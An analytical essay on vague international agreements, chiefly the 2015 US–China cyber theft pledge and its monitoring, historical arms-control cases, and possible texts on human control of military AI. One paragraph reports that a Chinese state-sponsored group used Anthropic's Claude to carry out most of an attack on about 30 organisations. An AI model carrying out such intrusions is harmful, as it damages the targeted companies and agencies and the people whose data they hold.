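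The cyber dialogue gave the pledge a forum for complaints, as the 1972 agreements on missiles and incidents at sea had. But a navy that receives a complaint about a pilot can usually find out what the pilot did and has some interest in disciplining him. China's delegation to the dialogue included the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that American prosecutors later linked to the thefts. The ministry had little reason to investigate itself and no reason to admit what it found.

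### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye published the most detailed figures on compliance in June 2016. It examined 72 hacker groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016. A compromise meant that a group had entered a victim's network from outside. Of the victims' networks, 182 were American and 80 were elsewhere. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and from the security products it had installed on their networks.

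News reports of the study give figures for four months. The first comes from a Washington Post article quoted by China Digital Times (2016), the third from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, and the second and fourth from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

| Month | Compromises | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 |
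| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the first indictments |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the pledge |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | Eight months after the pledge |

Nearly half of the fall from April 2014 to May 2016 had therefore happened by July 2015. FireEye also noticed a drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. It concluded that the pledge was only "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

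FireEye's chart shows the compromises that were active in each month, although news reports generally described the monthly figures as new attacks. If hackers had broken into 60 new networks every month, they would have passed the total of 262 in five months. A year-long break-in presumably appears 12 times. The chart is therefore a better guide to how many networks Chinese groups were inside than to how often they attacked.

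The figures for the most recent months are also the least reliable. The blog emptywheel (2016) noted that companies may not call in FireEye until months or years after a break-in, so the later figures could still rise. Late discovery could explain some of the drop to fewer than five in May 2016, which FireEye reported only weeks later. It is a weaker explanation for the drop from 70 to 40, because investigators had almost a year to find break-ins they had missed in July 2015.

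The number of compromises does not show how many broke the pledge. FireEye reported that 13 groups had entered the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge, and described ten cases or sets of cases. In two of these, the hackers packaged files, apparently to remove them from the network. The files concerned navigation software in one and technology used in US military projects in the other, so stealing either set could have passed as ordinary espionage. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave any of the networks after September 2015, but hackers who install a back door can return for files later.

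Another American security firm, CrowdStrike, had been much less encouraging in October 2015, when it said it had blocked Chinese attempts to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies since the pledge. The first attempt came one day after the announcement. These companies held little of interest to a military spy. The two firms' findings are compatible, because CrowdStrike counted attempts over three weeks and FireEye counted successful entries over three years.

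### Why the intrusions fell

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers believed China appeared to be keeping its promise. But a senior Obama administration official said the administration was still assessing the matter and was not ready to declare that China was fully complying.

FireEye offered several explanations that had little to do with the pledge. Xi was bringing the army's scattered cyber units under central control, and on 31 December 2015 he placed them in a new Strategic Support Force. His anti-corruption campaign also targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Army hackers may have carried out some of the commercial theft to earn money on the side. If so, Xi already wanted to stop it and gave up little by making the pledge.

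The timing fits American pressure better than either of these explanations. The first indictments came in May 2014, just as the decline began. The anti-corruption campaign had started more than a year earlier, and the Strategic Support Force was created more than a year later. This is only suggestive, since Xi had started other military reforms by the time the decline began. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought that the various pressures, including the threat of sanctions, had all contributed.

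The hackers may have become harder to detect. A State Department advisory council warned, in a report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'*, that the fall might reflect FireEye's limited view of recent Chinese activity. FireEye found that one group had adopted tools that were harder to detect after a report exposed its old ones. It saw no coordinated change in tactics across the groups, which is evidence against a general order to hide, but it could not count intrusions it failed to detect. Some groups also changed their targets. One stopped attacking American organisations and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, still using hacked American servers.

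Chinese commercial cyber theft probably did fall, and the pledge was probably a minor cause. Indictments and the threat of sanctions seem to have had more effect, though the pledge gave China a way to respond to them without admitting anything.

### The American accusations of 2018

At a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity in October 2017, the Trump administration and China said they would continue to carry out the 2015 commitments. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China had violated them. The administration used the report containing that finding to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so the Trade Representative had a reason to reach it. Yet in July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

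The most specific accusation came in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the two men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted "in association with" the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quotes the pledge and says the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China made.

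The case illustrates every difficulty in the wording. The defendants were employees of a private company, so China could deny knowing what they did. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10 accused of breaching U.S. military* notes that they allegedly took business secrets and the personal data of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Stealing the navy's data was ordinary espionage rather than commercial theft. The alleged campaign ran from 2006 to 2018, so much of it came before the pledge. The charges were conspiracy to hack computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. Prosecutors could prove all of these without showing that any Chinese company had received a stolen file, but a breach of the pledge depends on that. China denied the allegations, and no court has tested them because the defendants remained out of reach.

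The ministry's alleged role also makes the decline in intrusions that FireEye reported in 2016 harder to interpret. The officers indicted in 2014 belonged to the army. If commercial theft moved from the army to the ministry, a more careful intelligence service, FireEye may have recorded the drop in the army's activity but missed some of the ministry's.

### The pledge in 2025 and 2026

The pledge has no expiry date, and neither government has formally renounced it, but both now seldom mention it. They seem to have last reaffirmed it together in their statement of October 2017. In July 2021, when the United States charged four more Chinese citizens with hacking, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco accused China of disregarding its "bilateral and multilateral commitments", which presumably included this one. Neither government is known to have invoked it in the AI statements of 2026.

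Security firms' counts have risen again. CrowdStrike reported in early 2025 that Chinese-linked activity had increased by 150% in the previous year. This figure cannot be compared with FireEye's, because the two firms have different customers and count different things.

American complaints have also moved towards operations that the pledge never covered. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a joint warning about Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers entered telecommunications networks around the world. The agencies linked it to three Chinese companies that supply the army and the Ministry of State Security. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the same hackers had reached the email systems of congressional committee staff. American agencies also say that another group, Volt Typhoon, has entered power, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage in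 a war. China denies these accusations, and in October 2025 it accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

AI has also started to affect the evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. The targets included technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so some attacks might have broken the pledge and others not. The company could see the hackers' instructions to the model, which is more than a victim usually sees, but not who would use the stolen data.

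### Private firms and intelligence services as judges

The parties created no body to decide whether either had broken the pledge. In practice, American companies and intelligence services made that judgement. The senior official who declined to say China was complying in 2016 said FireEye's report would inform the government's monitoring.

FireEye's report of a steep fall is more credible because the company sells security products, and a rise would have been better for business. But what FireEye could see depended on who its customers were, and it admitted that it never finds a "smoking gun" when it attributes an attack. It infers a group's location from clues such as working hours and language settings, which a careful hacker can fake. China had dismissed Mandiant's 2013 findings as "irresponsible and unprofessional", and the pledge did not require China to treat later findings differently.

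An intelligence service may have better evidence, such as an intercepted order, but publishing it could reveal the source. Governments can also choose when to make accusations. In 2016 the Obama administration had an interest in protecting a diplomatic success, while the Trump administration needed to justify tariffs in 2018. Chinese conduct may well have worsened between those dates, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in the US assessment was due to new evidence.

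This pledge was still easier to monitor than a promise to keep humans in control of military AI would be. A hacker has to enter the victim's network and usually leaves traces there that the victim can examine and show to others. An army that lets software choose its targets does so on its own computers, so a security company working for the other side would have no traces to count.

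## Which designs held, which failed, and why

The eight cases differ in what they left open, how a rival could tell whether a party was complying, and whether any body existed to settle what the words meant.

| Agreement | What it left open | How a rival could see compliance | Body to settle meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statements on human control, 2024–2026 | What "control" and "involved" require | No known way | None, though AI talks are planned |
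| UN text on autonomous weapons, 2026 | How much control and judgement, and legal force | Attacks leave traces, software settings don't | Expert group, by consensus |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts, 2023–2026 | "Appropriate" and similar qualifiers | Only what each government publishes | None |
| US–Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | "Heavy" missiles, future defences | Satellites | Standing Consultative Commission |
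| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | "Well clear" | Crews on the spot | Yearly naval meetings |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Purposes and quantities | Mostly accidents and defectors | Review conferences, with no power to rule |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992 | Starting totals, "central" storage | Partly, through intelligence | None |
| Cyber theft pledge, 2015 | "Knowingly", and the thief's intent | Victims saw break-ins but not their purpose | Ministerial dialogue, 2015–2017 |

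The answers to the four questions about each agreement vary as much.

| Agreement | Did the main rivals join? | Did conduct change? | Was there a dispute over meaning? | Did firmer rules follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statements | Yes | No sign of it | Not yet | Not yet |
| UN text | Yes | Too early to tell | Conflicting readings from the first day | Two more years of talks |
| Political Declaration and REAIM | Mostly not | No evidence | Complaints about vagueness | No |
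| Missile agreements | Yes | Yes, but not on the SS-19 | Two serious ones | SALT II and later treaties |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Many small ones, which officers settled | A protocol in 1973 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Not in the Soviet Union | Few, since most concerned facts | Yearly declarations, no inspections |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Yes | Yes | Over storage, never resolved | No |
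| Cyber theft pledge | Yes | Perhaps slightly | An American charge of breach | No |

The number of rows marked "yes" does not give a success rate for vague agreements, because these eight cases are not a representative sample. The five older ones are included because their results are known, the United States took part in all eight, and talks that produced no text are missing. The cases are better suited to testing explanations, since one case that doesn't fit a theory can show where the theory stops working.

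Whether an agreement was legally binding explains little about whether it held. The largest withdrawals of weapons followed nonbinding pledges, while the binding Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Two other conditions fit the results better. Governments changed their conduct when a rival could detect a breach on its own, as at sea, or when they were giving up something they did not much want, as with nuclear artillery.

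### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the first of these features. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. A "closed" deal, meaning one without inspections, lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition is:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states compared with punishment, G is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose. Better detection raises the left side, while a more valuable weapon raises the right side.

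If d is too low, the states can try an "open" deal, which includes inspections. But inspectors may learn things that would help their own state in a war. When the access needed to reassure one state would give it too large a military advantage, no deal satisfies both.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily find one. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that hid weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped anyone planning a coup.

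Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for closer monitoring of one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

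The 1972 missile agreements fit the theory well, since satellites could count silos. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also fits well, since crews watched each other without entering anyone's base. The Biological Weapons Convention is consistent with the theory too, because the theory is about restraint rather than signing. States signed the convention even though they could not detect cheating, and the Soviet Union did not restrain itself after signing.

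The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are harder to explain, because both governments made deep cuts even though neither could count the other's warheads. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm if there were no deal. They treat the case in which it would not arm as uninteresting and set it aside. Much of what Bush and Gorbachev gave up belongs in that second case, which is also the most promising one for anyone designing an agreement without verification.

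The model also assumes that a state that sees forbidden conduct will recognise it as forbidden. The SS-19 was visible but broke no agreed rule, and companies that found Chinese hackers in their networks could not show why the hackers' government wanted the files. A vague term therefore protects a cheat much as poor intelligence does. If a rival has an 80% chance of seeing an act but only a 25% chance of then showing that it breaks the rule, the chance of a successful complaint is 20%.

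### Technology that is hard to tell apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspection riskier because inspectors will also see things they did not come to inspect.

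| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals with no inspections or tightly limited ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

Satellites moved from one corner of this table to the opposite one. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspections might reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed, although the two countries reached agreements on missiles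 in the same years.

Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider it flawed. They expect military AI to fall there too. The convention's history supports their view, but the sample of five technologies is small, and they classified the technologies themselves. They also excluded technologies, such as electricity, that only improve weapons. That rule would also exclude much of military AI, so their forecast about AI is an extrapolation.

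They advise limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, and accept that this means responding only after the damage is done. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a good precedent, since a captain could see how close another ship came. The cyber pledge also limited behaviour, but compliance was much harder to judge because it depended on intent. The Shenzhen understanding concerns behaviour too, but behaviour that takes place inside a command post. The advice works only if the other side can see the behaviour and tell from it whether the rule has been broken.

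Politics can still make an agreement possible when the technology does not. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 fits this argument. A government could not plan a negotiation around such an event, but it could have proposals ready.

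### Why governments choose soft or imprecise agreements

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise, binding, and subject to interpretation by an outside body. An agreement is softer if it is weaker on any of these points. They argue that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft agreements, which are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and leave room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop.

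This describes the 1991 pledges, which could not wait for a treaty, and the UN text, which governments could accept while disagreeing about whether it should become law. But the theory does not predict which soft agreements governments will keep. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention were both binding, left central terms open, and had no outside judge, but only the navies could see what the other side was doing.

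Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, has collected data on the wording of agreements in several fields. About 2% of the economic agreements in the data use vague language, compared with nearly 40% of those on human rights. Koremenos argues that governments choose imprecise wording for reasons that include the kind of problem they face and the number of states involved, and rejects the idea that vagueness makes an agreement worthless.

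The number of parties may partly explain why the UN text is vague, since 128 had to accept it. But it cannot explain why the Shenzhen understanding, which involved only two states, is even vaguer. Mutual suspicion and the lack of any way to check compliance seem more important there.

The same data show how unusual the eight cases are. Just over half of the agreements provide for some monitoring, and 63% of the disarmament agreements formally give an international organisation a role in it. Of the eight, only the Biological Weapons Convention has anything close to this, a small unit that collects declarations. These cases were therefore likely to show the weaknesses of agreements without inspections, and they provide much less evidence of what inspections can achieve.

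### An example with invented numbers

Whether to choose a vague text or a precise one depends on quantities that nobody can measure for military AI, but invented numbers can at least illustrate how those quantities interact.

Suppose a government gains 100 points from mutual restraint, loses 100 if it holds back while its rival evades the limit, and scores zero with no agreement. Under a vague text without inspections, the government thinks its rival has a 30% chance of evading the limit. A precise text with inspections reduces that chance to 5%, but the inspectors expose secrets worth 60 points.

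- **Vague text:** 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 100 = 40
- **Precise text with inspections:** 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 60 = 30

The vague text is better than the precise one, and both are better than nothing. Other numbers change the order.

| Chance of evasion under the vague text | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of vague text | Value of precise text | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 30 | Vague text |
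| 30% | 20 | 40 | 70 | Precise text |
| 60% | 60 | −20 | 30 | Precise text |
| 60% | 100 | −20 | −10 | No agreement |

With these values, a vague text is better than no agreement only if the chance of evasion is below 50%. At a 30% chance of evasion, the vague text is better than the precise one only if the secrets are worth more than 50.

The loss from being cheated matters as much as its probability. If that loss were 10 instead of 100, the vague text would still be worth 34 with a 60% chance of evasion. President George H. W. Bush was in roughly this position with nuclear artillery in 1991.

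A treaty can also set precise limits without requiring inspections. The ABM Treaty set exact limits on radars and interceptors, and satellites did much of the monitoring. If a precise text without inspections had a 15% chance of evasion and exposed no secrets, it would be worth 70, more than either option in the first comparison. This is the best design where it is possible, but it usually isn't possible for limits on software.

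The example is simplified. It treats evasion as a fixed chance, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model a state weighs the likely punishment before deciding whether to cheat. It also assumes that the rival would accept the precise text, although the Soviet Union would not accept precise text on heavy missiles in 1972.

Limits on targeting software are probably closest to the last row of the table. A rival could easily evade them, inspectors would learn where the software fails, and the software is valuable in war. Undetected evasion is much less likely for rules on how drones behave near foreign ships.

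### The case against vague agreements on AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most direct case against any such agreement with China. They argue that the United States would more or less obey whatever it signed, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not comply. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. They add that China is behind in advanced chips and models, so any rule that slows everyone helps it catch up.

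They also consider verification nearly impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors have nothing to count. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of the authors, though that does not make the argument wrong. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools and access to computing.

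The Soviet biological programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar are strong evidence for the first claim. Congress also held the Reagan administration to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, whereas no Soviet legislature would have constrained its government this way.

In other cases, closed states mostly kept their promises. The Soviet Union stayed within the agreed limit on silo size, and its navy stopped practices that the Americans complained about. Russia probably made most of the cuts in tactical warheads that it had announced. The United States, an open state, dropped its work on the Political Declaration without giving notice. Closed states are more likely to comply when a breach would be visible or when they give up little by complying, and the same is largely true of open states.

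Versailles is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed that inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. Better wording in the treaty would not have given them that will.

China has also pursued agreements on military AI less eagerly than their argument implies. Its delegation showed little interest in 2024, and China declined the Seoul and A Coruña texts. It has been more open to a UN protocol, but on terms that would ban only weapons it is unlikely to build.

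An open society reveals more to foreign intelligence than a closed one, whether or not it signs an agreement, so it gains more from inspecting the other side. It is most exposed under a binding, precise treaty without verification, because its own institutions will enforce the treaty while its rival's may not. A remark in a television interview gives American institutions little to enforce. The United States therefore risks less under the Shenzhen understanding than Dodge and Hochberg fear, mainly because the understanding requires so little.

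**False assurance.** A government may relax because it believes a rival has accepted a limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, adds that the United States is slow to act on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the example above, a government that estimates the chance of evasion at 30% when it is really 60% thinks it has gained 40 points when it has lost 20.

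The record only partly supports the institute's account. The United States and Britain handled their evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme privately, which fits that account, but American officials publicly accused Russia over its tactical nuclear weapons in 2004 and China over cyber theft in 2018. The United States also kept its nuclear deterrent, so its security never depended on Soviet compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

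A promise of human control over AI weapons would be dangerous if someone acted on it. A captain who believes a person is controlling an approaching Chinese drone may wait for an answer to a radio warning, but if software is flying the drone, an answer may never come. Governments could reduce this risk by telling their own forces plainly that such a promise does not describe how the other side's weapons work.

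The objection best supported by the cases is that vague wording postpones an argument and makes it worse. The SS-19 embittered members of Congress, and the quarrel over the ABM Treaty spread to an unrelated treaty. If the vague text in the first comparison had a 50% chance of causing a dispute that reduced its value by 30 points, its expected value would fall from 40 to 25, below that of the precise text.

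The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived many disputes because officers met privately every year to discuss specific incidents. The worst disputes came when a government had told its public that the text contained more than its rival had accepted. The Shenzhen understanding already has this problem, because China's account does not include the rule that Bessent described.

### Proposals for verifying and leaving an AI agreement

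Some proposals would allow more precise AI agreements, though mostly for large models rather than weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. It would give warning without capping what either country builds. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint technical body would compare with counts of chips.

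Daley thinks that better monitoring could make such a deal harder to reach. Records of how much computing a laboratory used may also reveal its schedule or weak points, and AI makes these easier to infer. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which renews the government's fear. Daley's partial remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design records that show only whether the inspected country is complying and that let it check what they disclosed. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

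Governments must judge how much doubt about compliance is acceptable, since that can't be settled with instruments. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Negotiators on AI could likewise leave out the activities that are hardest to detect.

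Lamberth and Scharre suggest two ways to address the problem of a state changing a weapon's software after inspectors leave. A device could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, or the permitted code could be fixed permanently in a chip. But an army might update its software for ordinary reasons just before a crisis, and the alert could look like preparation for war. Fixed code would be hard to repair when engineers found a fault.

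Exit clauses have received less attention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A state could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that the remaining parties could respond before a newcomer caught up.

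By the same reasoning, a notice period would not give a rival time to respond to a change in military software. An army that had promised to require human approval could remove the requirement with an update, perhaps within hours. Notice is more useful for things that take time to build, such as a fleet of armed drone boats.

A fixed term might help more with vague wording. The 1972 Interim Agreement lasted five years, so the two governments had to return to the subject, and they defined "heavy missile" in SALT II. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, and its parties spent 25 years without writing a definition of "strategic missile", and the one they finally wrote never took effect.

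### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

Negotiators could turn Bessent's account of the understanding into a shared text in at least three ways. The first would stay close to his narrowest phrasing, which covered only the launch of a major operation.

**A principle.** *A human will decide whether to begin any major military operation.*

Outsiders could check only that both governments had published the same sentence, but that would still improve on the present record. The United States would have little reason to resist, since its forces already work this way. China might object to a sentence about its armed forces and prefer Xi's more general statement about keeping AI under human control.

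The leaders could adopt this version quickly. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, said they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Officials would then need a review meeting to settle whether sending six drones against a patrol boat is a "major" operation, and whether the human decision covers only the start. They would also need to confirm that the American term "super intelligence" and the Chinese term for AI mean the same thing. The planned dialogue might be a suitable place for this review, since before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of AI.

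**A rule with defined terms.** *Before an uncrewed craft attacks, a person who knows what the target is, and is able to refuse, will approve that target. Automatic defences against incoming missiles and drones are exempt.*

After an attack, investigators could establish from the wreckage what the drone had hit, but they could not tell whether anyone had approved the target unless the attacker produced its records. Both armed forces would worry about jamming, because a drone that lost its radio link would have to abandon the attack. The rule would also slow down decisions that China's forces want AI to speed up. American officials would probably say that it goes beyond Pentagon policy, which does not require a person to approve every target.

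A review meeting would have to decide whether approving a group of four radars counts as approving each one, and whether a cruise missile is an uncrewed craft. If it is not, the rule would not cover a strike like the one on the school in Minab. Even if it is, the officer who approved that strike might have complied, because they "knew" what the target was from a database that was wrong.

**A rule with numbers.** *An officer will have at least five minutes to examine each target and will approve it no more than 30 minutes before the attack. Each government will keep tamper-evident records and produce them within 72 hours of a complaint. In peacetime, armed uncrewed craft will stay five nautical miles from the other side's crewed ships.*

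The figures are only illustrations. A ship's radar could measure the distance, and anyone could tell whether the records had arrived on time. The contents of the records would be harder to trust, because tamper-evident storage can show that nobody altered an entry later but not that the officer spent those five minutes looking at the target. The distance at sea is the part of this version that a rival could check best, but it has the least to do with human control.

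It would also meet the most resistance. The US Navy refused fixed distances in 1972, and China would not want a rule that seemed to accept American surveillance off its coast. Neither government would willingly hand over records that showed how well its sensors perform, and the 30-minute limit would rule out munitions that search for hours without contact.

A review meeting would at least have specific cases to discuss, such as a drone boat that drifted inside five miles after its engine failed, or a strait too narrow for the rule. It would also need to agree on how much a government may black out. Otherwise a government could meet the 72-hour deadline with a page showing only an officer's name and a time.
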